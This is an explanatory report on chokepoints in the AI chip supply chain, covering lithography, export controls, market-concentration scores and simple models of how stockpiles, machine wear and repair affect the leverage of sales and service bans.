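# Choosing Chokepoints in the AI Chip Supply Chain: Substitutes, Stockpiles and Repair

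## How an AI chip is made and where outsiders can intervene

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor that does many simple calculations at once, as training and running an AI model requires. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for video games. Making one takes hundreds of steps, spread across companies in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. At some steps, only one to three companies in the world can do the work. Such a step is called a chokepoint because whoever governs those companies can cut off, monitor or set conditions on what comes after it.

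Governments already use chokepoints. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and the Netherlands and Japan have added their own controls on the machines. Researchers working on international AI agreements want to use the same chokepoints to count chips and check how their owners use them. How well any of this works depends on how fast the target (the state or company whose access a government restricts) can find a replacement, what it already owns, and how long its equipment lasts without the maker's help.

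### From design file to data centre

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI accelerators, designs its chips but owns no chip factory. Its engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to simulate the circuit, check it for errors and lay out billions of transistors. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, names Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA as the main suppliers of this software. Designers also license ready-made circuit blocks, many from the British company Arm. AMD competes with Nvidia, Google and Amazon design accelerators for their own data centres, and Huawei designs them in China.

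Chip design looks like a weak chokepoint. Lin points out in *Beyond TSMC and EUV* that software and intellectual property cross borders more easily than machines do. Huawei has also released several phone processors without access to Western design tools.

The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that fabricates chips for others. Nvidia mainly uses TSMC of Taiwan for its accelerators. Samsung and Intel also run leading-edge plants, and SMIC is the most advanced foundry in China. The plant, or fab, builds the circuit up in layers on a wafer, a polished disc of silicon. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive resist, print a pattern on the resist with light (lithography), develop the pattern, etch away the material that the resist leaves bare, and strip off the remaining resist. For some layers, they also implant ions to change how the silicon conducts.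 According to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, a wafer can take up to six months to go through this process.

ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan are the leading makers of deposition, etching and inspection machines. Marciniak stresses that these types of machine cannot replace one another, so a fab that lacks one essential type cannot run, however many it has of the others. There are therefore more possible chokepoints than news coverage suggests. Using market data from about 2021, Lin found that two Japanese firms made nearly all the tools that coat wafers with resist.

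An accelerator calculates faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data, so it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. HBM is made separately from the processor, and its three major suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. TSMC then cuts the processor wafer into single chips, or dies, and joins each working die to its memory stacks on a shared base with very fine wiring. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's process for it is called CoWoS. Specialist packaging companies such as ASE and Amkor handle simpler chips, but the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* reports that the leading foundries are keeping more of the advanced work in-house.

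Contract manufacturers, such as Taiwan's Foxconn and Quanta, mount the packaged accelerators on boards, add ordinary processors, networking, power supply and cooling, and deliver complete servers. The buyer is usually a data-centre operator. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest operators that rent out computing power, and Oracle and CoreWeave also rent it out. From this point on, a chip and its user may be in different countries.

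### How lithography works, and what multipatterning buys

A lithography machine is a projector that shrinks its picture. It sends light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer (or, in the newest machines, reflects light off one), and the optics focus a reduced image on the wafer. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly, ASML explains, and prints the next copy. How fine the picture can be follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

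CD = k₁ · λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics collect and focus. The factor k₁ stands for everything else in the process, and ASML gives its physical limit as 0.25.

Immersion DUV machines project deep ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm), through a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The water raises the numerical aperture, which could not otherwise exceed 1, to 1.35 in ASML's machines. With k₁ at its limit of 0.25, the formula gives 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm. EUV machines use extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nm and have a numerical aperture of 0.33 in the standard model, which gives about 10 nm. Their numerical aperture is about four times smaller than that of immersion DUV machines, but the fourteen times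 shorter wavelength more than compensates. The newest EUV model, with an aperture of 0.55, reaches about 6 nm. In practice, factories stay some way above all of these values.

The same short wavelength makes the machine very hard to build, and only ASML sells one. Most materials absorb EUV light, so the machine has to steer it with mirrors in a vacuum chamber instead of lenses. To make the light, the machine flattens a falling droplet of tin with one laser pulse and turns it into glowing plasma with a stronger one, 50,000 times a second. Each machine has roughly 700,000 parts and costs about $180 million, according to Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*.

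EUV has not made the older machines obsolete. Even on TSMC's 3 nm process it prints only a handful of critical layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, and immersion machines do most of the rest. ("3 nm" and "7 nm" are names for generations of process, and no longer the size of anything on the chip.)

A chipmaker without EUV can get below the immersion limit through multipatterning, which means working on one layer several times. In the simplest version, the fab prints every second line, etches it, and prints the lines in between with another mask. In another version, the fab prints widely spaced lines once, coats their sides with a thin film, and removes the original lines. This leaves two walls of film for each original line, which halves the spacing. Repeating the process reduces it to a quarter of the original.

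SMIC commercially produces chips with features finer than a single immersion exposure can print. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, cut open a Huawei phone processor made with SMIC's newest process, N+3, and found that its transistor fins repeat about every 32 nm. The finest pattern a single immersion exposure can print repeats about every 71 nm. The measurements are consistent with SMIC printing a pattern that repeats every 128 nm and then dividing that spacing by four. The chip has 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, an older process that uses EUV.

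So multipatterning can close the gap in density, at least with a process several generations old, but it takes more time and lowers yield, the share of dies that work. Tom's Hardware reports that 7 nm takes up to 34 patterning steps with DUV, against nine with EUV. The newsletter ChinaTalk, counting by layer, gives three to four passes through the scanner for a few critical layers. Each extra pass occupies a machine that could be printing another wafer, has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres, and adds another chance of a defect.

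Defects ruin a larger share of AI chips than of phone chips because AI chips are larger. In the simplest model of yield, the share of good dies is e^(−A·D), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. With an illustrative D of 0.2 per square centimetre, Huawei's 1.4-square-centimetre phone processor would yield about 76%, and an 8-square-centimetre accelerator about 20%. Chipmakers recover some of the loss by selling accelerators with the faulty parts switched off, but larger chips should still have lower yields. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) likewise forecasts that N+3 will give low yields for data-centre chips.

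The limit of multiple patterning without EUV is less certain than engineers once thought. An older article in Semiconductor Engineering warned that 5 nm without EUV might require eightfold patterning, which the industry considered close to unworkable. STEEL Team and colleagues now outline how SMIC could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process by using fourfold patterning on more layers, though they expect this to be slower, more expensive and less tolerant of error than the last advance.

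### Denial, visibility and conditions

A government can want three things from a chokepoint in the AI chip supply chain: denial, visibility and conditions. Denial means cutting an adversary off from a network, and visibility means gathering information on what passes through it. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces these two aims to the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. Setting conditions means using threats to win concessions, and Akimitsu cites economists who model how a dominant state does this.

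Denial means blocking or slowing the target's access to computing power. It requires no cooperation from the target, and it lasts until the target has a substitute.

Visibility means knowing where chips go. *How to Catch a GPU*, a 2026 study of how states could verify an AI agreement, proposes tracking every new chip the agreement covers from fabrication through testing and packaging to its place in a registered facility. This might be practical because new chips enter the market from a small number of sources, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), so inspectors would have few sites to watch. The scheme's weak point is any plant outside it, so *How to Catch a GPU* proposes halting production at any fab that inspectors cannot track. It acknowledges that this becomes harder as an agreement extends to less powerful chips, which simpler plants can make.

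A supplier can keep selling but attach conditions. A buyer might have to admit inspectors, or run only certain kinds of work on its chips. *The Closing Window* proposes allowing chipmaking equipment into a country only if that country is likely to comply with later verification. Checking compliance is difficult, because the devices that could distinguish training a model from running one are still prototypes and demonstrations. The conditions can also be purely political. In 2025 the US government put broad restrictions on chip design software for China, then lifted them less than two months later as part of a trade deal that involved rare earths.

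These aims conflict. Denial gives the target a strong reason to develop its own suppliers, and once it has them, outsiders can no longer see its chips and have little left to offer in exchange for accepting conditions. Something like this may be happening in China. STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC is licensing its two latest processes to another foundry group, Hua Hong, on the government's instructions.

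### Flows and stocks

Sales restrictions affect the flow of new machines and chips to the target, but not directly its stock, meaning the machines and chips it has already installed or stored. A scanner in Shanghai prints as many wafers the day after a sales ban as it did the day before. Such machines can last a long time, and ASML estimates that about 95% of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use.

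The stock at one step produces the flow at the next, as when installed lithography machines make new chips and installed chips provide computing power. A ban on selling machines therefore takes longer to affect AI developers than a ban on selling chips, because fabs can keep making chips with the machines they have. Cutting off rented computing power is fastest, because the customer holds no stock and the operator can close the account the same day. Installed machines also need a flow of spare parts and visits from service engineers, which gives a supplier some leverage over machines it sold years ago.

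### The legal tools

Governments intervene in these steps mainly through export controls, which are laws that forbid companies to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system. An exporter tells the bureau what it wants to ship, to whom and for what use, and the bureau approves the request, refuses it, or approves it with conditions.

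US export controls can restrict specific products or specific buyers. The rules of 2022 and 2023 define restricted AI chips by performance thresholds, under control numbers 3A090 and 4A090 (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exporters may not send specified goods without a licence, even if other buyers could get those goods freely. The US added Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020. When know-how spreads to companies that are not on the list, its restrictions do not apply to them.

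Neither tool would ordinarily apply to a chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan, but the foreign direct product rule extends US controls to certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Since practically every advanced fab uses American machines, the rule can apply to chips made in almost any of them. Washington applied a version of it to Huawei in 2020, and late that year TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, which had been one of its largest customers. The Dutch government separately licenses exports of ASML's machines, and in June 2023 it published rules that cover the more advanced immersion models.

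All of these tools apply at the moment of sale. They remain effective afterwards only if officials can tell where a chip ended up, whether it passed through a third country, and whether a barred company is renting the same computing power from a cloud provider. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the controls themselves do not provide this information.

What a chokepoint is worth comes down to its leverage: how much a cut-off, or the threat of one, reduces what the target can do, and for how long. For lithography machines and their upkeep, fabrication, memory and packaging, finished chips, cloud capacity and critical minerals alike, that turns on five questions:

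1. Who controls the step, and which government can give that company orders?
2. How many years would the target need to find or build a substitute in the quantity and quality it needs?
3. What does the target already hold, installed or in storage?
4. How long will that keep working without the original supplier?
5. Where a government has already tried to use the step, what happened?

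## The criteria used to rank chokepoints

Published rankings of chokepoints deal mostly with who controls a step. They give less attention to how long a substitute would take, and very little to what the target already has or how long that would last. The rankings were also made for different purposes, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about which step matters most.

### Four properties of computing power

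Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked why a government that wants to influence AI should concern itself with hardware at all. AI developers also need data and algorithms, but anyone who has those can copy them and pass them on at almost no cost. Computing power, or compute, has four properties that make it easier to govern:

- Detectability: training a large AI model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power, which is hard to hide.
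- Excludability: a chip is a physical object, so a seller or a government can keep it from someone.
- Quantifiability: people can measure, report and verify how much computing power they have.
- Supply chain concentration: a few companies dominate several steps of production, and they cannot expand output quickly.

The authors argue that these properties let a government see who is developing advanced AI, influence which systems get built and by whom, and enforce rules on developers.

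This is a case for governing compute in general, but the same properties can be used to compare production steps. EUV lithography machines do well on all four because they are very large and ASML sells only a few dozen a year. Chip design software does badly on excludability because it crosses borders easily. Finished chips are physical and countable, but small enough to smuggle. Sastry and colleagues list diversion, evasion and decoupling (the target building its own supply chain) among the risks of governing compute.

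Better algorithms are another risk on the list, and they weaken every chokepoint at once. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a developer with a third of a rival's compute could match the rival's current results in about a year, if it learned of the new methods.

### Measuring concentration

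Of the four properties, concentration is the easiest to put a number on. Akimitsu scores each step with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge mergers. The index is the sum of the squared market shares, in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The largest of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory has about 57% of the market. Shares of 57%, 22% and 21% reproduce Akimitsu's score exactly: 57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174. Squaring gives large suppliers more weight, so a market with one very large firm and many small ones scores higher than a market with a few firms of equal size. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, which is about 2.4 here.

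| Step | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| EUV lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

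US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, and only cloud infrastructure in this table falls below that. Akimitsu's main finding is that concentration tends to increase further back in the supply chain, from AI models to machines and raw materials, while regulators and the public pay most attention to the models.

Akimitsu leaves out the squared market shares of small suppliers that his sources report only as a group, so his scores are lower bounds. The omission rarely matters much. In advanced packaging, for example, the score would rise only from 8,100 to 8,200 if a single rival held the remaining 10%.

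Whether to count companies or countries matters far more. The three largest cloud companies are all American, so counting by country would give cloud infrastructure a score of at least 63², or 3,969, instead of 1,410. For the developers of leading AI models, Akimitsu reports scores of about 490 by organisation in 2025 and about 5,500 by country in 2026. The score by company is more useful to a customer looking for another cloud provider, while the score by country is more useful to a government that can give orders to every provider in its territory.

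The score also depends on how the market is defined. Lithography scores 10,000 because Akimitsu counts only EUV machines, reasoning that users have no substitute for that step. But SMIC has used immersion machines and multipatterning to match the transistor density of an older EUV process. For a chipmaker that will accept higher costs and lower yields, the market includes more than EUV machines, and the true score is lower.

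Some of the data are also approximate. For cloud infrastructure, Akimitsu uses revenue in place of installed computing power, and several chip figures are analysts' estimates that change from quarter to quarter.

### Lost inputs and dearer inputs

A company that controls a concentrated step could raise its price or stop selling. Akimitsu argues that for the minerals in AI hardware, only a stop in sales is a serious threat. The reason is the input's share of the product's cost:

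θ = p · x / C

Here p is the price of the input, x is the quantity used in one unit of the product, and C is the cost of making that unit. If the price of the input rises by 1%, the cost of the product rises by θ percent. Suppose gallium made up 0.1% of the cost of a chip (an invented figure). If its price tripled, the chip would cost 0.2% more, which its maker would hardly notice. But if the maker needed gallium and could not get any, it could not produce the chip at any price.

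The same formula gives a different result for finished chips. Akimitsu cites an Epoch AI estimate that servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre. If smugglers charged 50% more than the normal price for servers, the data centre would cost about 30% more. A restriction on chips can therefore hurt the target even if some are smuggled in, while a restriction on a cheap mineral has to stop most of the supply to have much effect.

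### What a concentration score leaves out

Advanced packaging and rare-earth processing both score 8,100, because TSMC does 90% of the packaging and China does 90% of the processing. The two steps do not necessarily give equal leverage.

Concentration scores do not measure how long substitution would take. Gallium scores higher than tungsten (9,804 against 6,242), yet Akimitsu considers gallium easier to replace. Alumina refineries outside China could recover gallium by adding equipment to existing plants, whereas he sees no quick way to replace lost tungsten. He also cites research on natural disasters in which customers lost most when the missing input was specialised and hard to replace. Concentration and slow substitution often occur together because both can result from a technology that is hard to master, but a supplier can also dominate a market simply because it is cheapest.

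Market shares describe current sales, but not the machines and spare parts the target already has or how long it can keep those machines working.

The criteria also omit enforcement. Officials can track a few dozen lithography machines far more easily than a large number of chips that fit in a suitcase. Smuggled chips tend to leave no formal records, as *The Closing Window* points out, so nobody may know how much of the restriction has failed.

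Finally, politics limits which chokepoints a country can use. The government of the supplier's country has to agree to the restriction, and the target may retaliate through a chokepoint of its own, since a country that dominates one step may depend on its target for another. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) notes that Beijing restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare-earth magnets between 2023 and 2025.

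### Estimating substitutability from trade data

Researchers at the University of Virginia's National Security Data and Policy Institute (NSDPI) have tried to identify suppliers that would be hard to replace. Their *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* (2025) is a series of papers on the materials that go into microelectronics and the countries that export them.

The opening paper, from April 2025, mapped the supply of 18 essential materials. NSDPI found that many are by-products of other materials, such as zinc, lead and bauxite. This complicates substitution, because a country that wants more of a by-product may have to find a company already processing the main material.

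In June, the researchers used United Nations trade records from 2017 to 2024 to rank countries by the shock that would follow if each stopped trading these materials. According to NSDPI, the United States is especially exposed to exporters of processed inputs, including China, Britain and Germany, and also depends heavily on Brazil. China generally depends less on its suppliers, but it relies heavily on Brazil, Myanmar and Thailand.

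A supplier whose loss causes a large shock may still be replaceable, since buyers may only need time to sign new contracts. In the July paper on lock-in and substitutability, the researchers therefore looked for countries with both a large effect on total trade flow and an unusual pattern of exports, reasoning that few others could replace such a country. They used network analysis and machine learning to find candidates, then examined the top-ranked countries by hand for possible substitutes. The method identified the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Turkey, the United States and Japan.

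China is missing from that list, and NSDPI acknowledges that the initial results give it too little weight. A search for unusual export patterns may miss a country that exports almost everything. The researchers also warn that trade data reflect past investment, and that a habit or preference can look like a real constraint. Their ranking is a reasonable starting point for finding overlooked suppliers of materials, but it does not cover the steps in making an AI chip. Because it underrates China, it also needs more testing before a government relies on it.

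### A framework based on judgement

Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026), in *Technological Chokepoints*, take the opposite approach. They wrote their framework for the Tony Blair Institute, a policy institute that advises governments, and they rely on structured expert judgement because they think that many of the important factors cannot be measured reliably. The framework is meant mainly for middle powers that want to know which of their own dependencies to worry about. It has three parts, each with four indicators that analysts score from 1 (very low risk) to 5 (very high risk):

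- Exposure covers the availability of substitutes, the time to replace the input, the concentration of suppliers and the cost of switching.
- Strategic importance covers military relevance, the political alignment of suppliers, the number of sectors that depend on the input and its importance to future innovation.
- Feasibility covers whether the country could build its own supply, turn to allies, shape the market through purchasing and standards, or bargain with a chokepoint that it controls.

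Analysts score the parts in that order, match each case to a written description, name the main constraint and state how confident they are. Scoring the parts separately keeps analysts from assuming that a government can fix a problem just because the problem is serious.

The framework improves on the HHI by separating concentration from substitutability, since an input with a dominant supplier can still be easy to replace, and buyers may be unable to switch even when there are several suppliers. It also scores time to replace, but only coarsely. An input that takes one to three years to replace scores 4, and one that takes longer, or may never be replaceable, scores 5. A four-year delay and a fifteen-year delay therefore get the same score, although for AI chips the difference could decide whether a restriction is worthwhile. None of the 12 indicators covers stockpiles or repair.

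Sim and colleagues also use the framework in reverse, to ask how much leverage ASML gives the Netherlands. On exposure, EUV machines are about as strong a chokepoint as one could find, since creating an alternative would take years. But Sim and colleagues doubt that the Dutch government could use this position freely, because it coordinates export decisions with Washington and depends on the United States for its security. ASML also has few major customers and develops its machines closely with them, so they think losing a key market could destroy the company. That seems more plausible for Taiwan or South Korea than for China, which has never received EUV machines. Sim and colleagues also note that US export controls are part of the reason China has increased its efforts to make its own chips. They advise keeping such leverage within an alliance as a deterrent and using it rarely.

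### The ranking depends on the purpose

One step in the supply chain might have a single supplier with a single factory, which a rival could replace in a year. A second step might have six suppliers in three allied countries, which the rival would need ten years to replace. The first step ranks far higher on the HHI, a measure of market concentration. But a government that wants to deny the rival computing power would prefer to restrict the second, provided all three allies cooperated, because the restriction could last ten times as long.

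Inspectors checking an international agreement might prefer a chokepoint with a single factory, because they would have only one site to watch. How quickly the target could find a substitute would matter less to them, as long as it had no reason to build a plant elsewhere. *The Closing Window* takes this perspective, asking how governments could preserve the option of restraining AI development later, even if they do not want to do so now. It finds new chips considerably easier to track than chips that have already been sold, because new chips come from so few plants. States that expect a ban might also stockpile chips.

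*The Closing Window* therefore recommends keeping the supply chain concentrated, with export controls on chipmaking equipment to stop more states from acquiring advanced fabs. Akimitsu instead recommends spreading production of many materials across more countries through subsidies, guaranteed purchases and new refineries. He is concerned that buyers could lose their supply, whereas *The Closing Window* focuses on the risk that inspectors lose track of new chips. Each additional source of supply makes buyers safer but gives inspectors another place to watch.

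The export controls recommended for preserving concentration may also break it up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own innovation, while very loose ones allow constant evasion. If the model is right, controls preserve concentration only within a middle range of strictness, which is hard to identify in advance.

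*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also warns that concentration "is not guaranteed to persist", whatever governments do. An explicit aim of China's investment is to reduce its dependence on foreign chipmaking, and experts disagree about the country's progress. Some experts cited in the study consider China generations behind in areas such as EUV, and years if not decades from self-sufficiency. Another points to Chinese chips that come close to recent Western designs. These views are partly compatible, because a country can design good chips, and even fabricate some, long before it can make every machine the process requires.

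How long supply needs to stay concentrated depends on the plan. Inspectors could start counting new chips at existing plants fairly soon. A plan that relies on meters built into the chips needs much longer. The study cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to become widespread enough. For those five and a half to eight years, the countries that host the main suppliers would have to keep enough control over production to insist on the meters.

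A government that wants to set conditions must be able to restore access as well as cut it off, because the target has little reason to comply if the supply will not come back.

### Criteria for comparing cases

No single score can combine all of this, since the weights depend on the purpose, and one weakness can cancel several strengths. A long time to substitute is of little use, for instance, against a target whose stockpile lasts just as long. Eight criteria, which build on the five questions about leverage, allow a comparison of very different steps:

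1. Control: how many companies can perform the step at the required quality, and which governments can give them orders. The HHI helps here, if it is clear whether it counts companies or countries and which products it includes.
2. Consent: whether those governments and companies would join a restriction and keep to it, given the sales and political goodwill they would lose.
3. Time to substitute: the years from a cut-off until the target has a replacement in the quantity and quality it needs, whether from another supplier, its own industry or a different method. A working prototype is not yet a substitute.
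4. Holdings: the target's installed base and its stockpile. For anything the target uses up, the useful measure is how many years the stockpile would last at the normal rate of use.
5. Repairability: how far the target can keep its equipment working without the original supplier. The best measure is the loss rate, the share of the installed base that stops working for good each year despite repairs.
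6. Enforceability: how much of the restricted product or service would reach the target anyway, through smuggling, third countries, front companies or rented access.
7. Retaliation: what the target could withhold in return, and how long the countries behind the restriction could manage without it.
8. Visibility: how many sites inspectors would have to watch to account for all new output, including any plants outside the agreement.

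## How stockpiles, wear and repair change a chokepoint's leverage

A cut-off does little harm at first if the target has spare parts and working machines, and the harm ends once the target has a replacement. The total harm therefore depends on what the target already has, how well it can be repaired, and how long a substitute takes. A simple model shows how these factors combine. Its rates are assumed, to keep the arithmetic easy, but real machines and chips fail at rates that depend on their design, workload and upkeep.

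### The loss rate

Suppose that a share f of a chipmaker's machines breaks down each year, and that its own engineers can repair a share r of those breakdowns without the supplier. The rest are permanent losses, so the loss rate is

L = f · (1 − r)

If 40% of the machines break down each year and the chipmaker can repair half of those, L is 20%. A fleet of K machines that receives no new ones shrinks after t years to

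K · (1 − L)^t

and its half-life, the time until half of it is gone, is

ln 2 / −ln(1 − L)

The half-life is about 7.3 years at a loss rate L of 9%, 3.1 years at 20%, and one year at 50%. Training repair engineers can help as much as more reliable machines. If the chipmaker learned to repair three quarters of breakdowns instead of half, L would fall from 20% to 10%, just as if breakdowns had halved, and the half-life would rise from 3.1 to 6.6 years.

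A stock of spare parts postpones the decline. If the chipmaker has P parts and uses u of them a year, they last P/u years.

These formulas assume that a machine is equally likely to fail at any age. Suppose instead that every machine lasts exactly ten years and the chipmaker bought its fleet evenly over the past ten. It would lose a tenth of the original fleet each year and have nothing left after ten years, whereas a constant loss rate of 10% a year would leave 35%. The formulas also ignore the time machines spend waiting for repair. If a fifth of the fleet has a repairable breakdown each year and each repair takes three months, about 5% of the fleet is idle at any time. Repairs would probably take longer without the supplier's engineers, so output could fall before the chipmaker has permanently lost any machines.

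### A worked example

A chipmaker has 100 machines and plans to add 30 a year. A foreign government bans sales of new machines but lets the supplier continue repairs. If repairs keep the whole fleet running, the chipmaker will have 100 machines after three years instead of 190.

If the government also bans parts and service, the fleet shrinks by 20% a year at the rates above (f = 40%, r = 50%). Suppose the chipmaker had stored enough parts for one year, which is 20 if each repair it cannot manage alone takes one, and its engineers know how to fit them. Suppose also that a domestic manufacturer delivers 20 equally good machines in year three.

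| End of year | No restriction | Sales ban only | Sales and service ban | Both bans, with stored parts and domestic machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| 2 | 160 | 100 | 64 | 80 |
| 3 | 190 | 100 | 51 | 84 |

The service ban has no effect on the size of the fleet until the parts run out, and the fleet starts to recover when the domestic machines arrive. The leverage from denying service therefore lasts for roughly

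W = T − P/u

where T is the time to substitute in years. If the stored parts last as long as the substitute takes, W is zero and the fleet never shrinks. The sales ban works differently, because it costs the chipmaker growth from the start. Even with unlimited parts, it would have 100 machines after three years instead of 190.

A few domestic machines are not enough to end the leverage. Holding a fleet of K machines steady at loss rate L takes L · K new machines a year. If the chipmaker receives H new machines every year, its fleet eventually settles at H/L, whatever its starting size. Twenty machines a year support a fleet of 100 at a loss rate of 20%, and a fleet of 200 at 10%, so a target that is good at repairs needs a much smaller machine industry of its own.

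### Stripping machines for parts

The machines that the chipmaker gives up on still contain parts that work. If the parts from one written-off machine can repair s others, then out of every 1 + s machines that would otherwise be lost, the chipmaker loses only one:

L = f · (1 − r) / (1 + s)

With s = 1, the loss rate in the example falls from 20% to 10%. After three years, the chipmaker has 73 machines instead of 51, without importing anything. It could also strip partly worn machines that still run, if their parts would keep several machines going that are more productive.

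This works only if different parts fail in different machines. If the same component wears out in all of them, a written-off machine lacks the part the others need, and s is close to zero. A government that wants to keep its leverage over repairs should therefore pay most attention to components that wear out in every machine and that the target cannot make.

### Substitutes arrive gradually

The target is likely to adapt gradually, first with poor and expensive alternatives and later with better ones, although the example assumes that substitution happens all at once on a set date. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), which models how a disruption spreads from one industry to others, concludes that sanctions can have very different effects in the short and long run, depending on how well the target's industries can reallocate over time.

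A standard formula from trade economics gives a sense of how large the difference can be. Itskhoki and Ribakova (2024), in *The Economics of Sanctions*, use it to measure what a country gains from trade, which is also what it would lose if all trade stopped:

loss = 1 − λ^(1/ε)

Here λ is the share of spending that goes to domestic goods, and ε, the trade elasticity, measures how easily buyers can replace imports with domestic goods. To illustrate, if a country spends 80% of its money at home, the loss is 20% of real income when ε is 1 and about 5% when ε is 4. If ε is low just after a cut-off and rises as firms adapt, most of the damage comes early. The formula covers a whole economy and does not account for stockpiles. For a specialised part with no substitute, ε may be close to zero at first, but a stockpile of that part would delay the damage.

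How soon a target has a substitute also depends on what it does before the cut-off. Arad and Hillman's *Embargo Threat, Learning and Departure from Comparative Advantage* adds learning by doing to earlier models of embargo threats, so a country that makes a good now can make it more cheaply later. It may therefore make sense for a threatened country to produce the good at home while imports are still cheaper. In the model above, T is shorter for a target that started making the good before the cut-off.

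### When growth elsewhere matters more than wear

A target can fall behind without losing a single machine or chip. If everyone else's stock grows by a factor g each year, a stock that receives no additions has, after t years, the relative size

((1 − L) / g)^t

If everyone else's stock doubles every year, a target's frozen stock falls to 25% of its former relative size in two years, even if nothing breaks. With annual losses of 9%, it falls to 21%. Wear adds only four percentage points to the decline because a yearly doubling elsewhere shrinks the target's relative stock as much as losing half of it every year would.

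Doubling is a cautious assumption for AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, reports in its newsletter *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, and it expects similar growth in 2026. At that pace, a frozen stock would fall to 11% in two years without wear and to 9% with it. Epoch AI has also found that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, the total stock would eventually grow at the same rate, and a frozen stock would fall to 16% in two years.

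*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile because they are rare, expensive and soon outdated. *The Closing Window* nevertheless warns that states might hoard computing power before a ban. Both can be right, because a stockpile too outdated to keep up with the leaders may still be large enough to be dangerous. *The Closing Window* says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but that a cluster of only a few can then run it.

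So a ban on chip sales can work well against a target that wants to lead in AI, even if its existing chips last for decades, but it does much less against one that only wants to keep running its current models.

### If all production stopped

Wear matters most if nobody receives new chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, favors letting production continue under monitoring. It discusses a ban on all AI chip production as a fallback if inspectors could not track new chips or prevent smuggling. Under a ban, inspectors would still have to check that plants had closed or were making only other kinds of chips.

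Under such a ban, the world's stock would shrink only through wear. At a loss rate of 9% a year, 62% would be left after five years, so the treaty's supporters could not rely on wear alone for a quick reduction.

That result depends heavily on the assumed rate. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation and the closest published counterpart to the model here, assumes that the stock of computing power depreciates at a rate of 0.3 a year. If this means that 30% is lost each year, 17% of the stock would remain after five years. The 0.3 rate comes from the Titan supercomputer, which ran 18,688 GPUs at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States from 2012 to 2019. The GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing.

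The 30% figure is probably too high for this purpose. It counts failures before any repair, so it corresponds to f in the model and equals L only if nobody can repair anything. If operators could repair half of the failed chips, L would be 15%, and 44% of the stock would be left after five years. Some of Titan's GPUs also failed much earlier than expected, and their 2017 replacements lasted significantly longer. Failure rates for current accelerators would be a better guide than those of a computer from 2012.

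### Why early announcements invite stockpiling

Storing spare parts costs money, so companies normally keep few of them. Buying an extra one makes sense if

q · v > h

where q is the probability of a cut-off, v is what the part would be worth after it, and h is the cost of buying and holding the part early. If v is 20 times h, the purchase pays off as soon as a cut-off is more than 5% likely. A rumour may be enough, and an official announcement raises q to nearly 1.

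How much the target can stockpile before a ban depends on the supplier's spare capacity. If the ban is announced N years ahead and the supplier then delivers parts at m times the rate at which the target uses them, the stockpile will last (m − 1) · N years once the ban starts. For example, one year's notice with double deliveries gives the target an extra year of parts. If the supplier is already working at full capacity for other customers, m stays close to 1 and the notice adds little to the stockpile.

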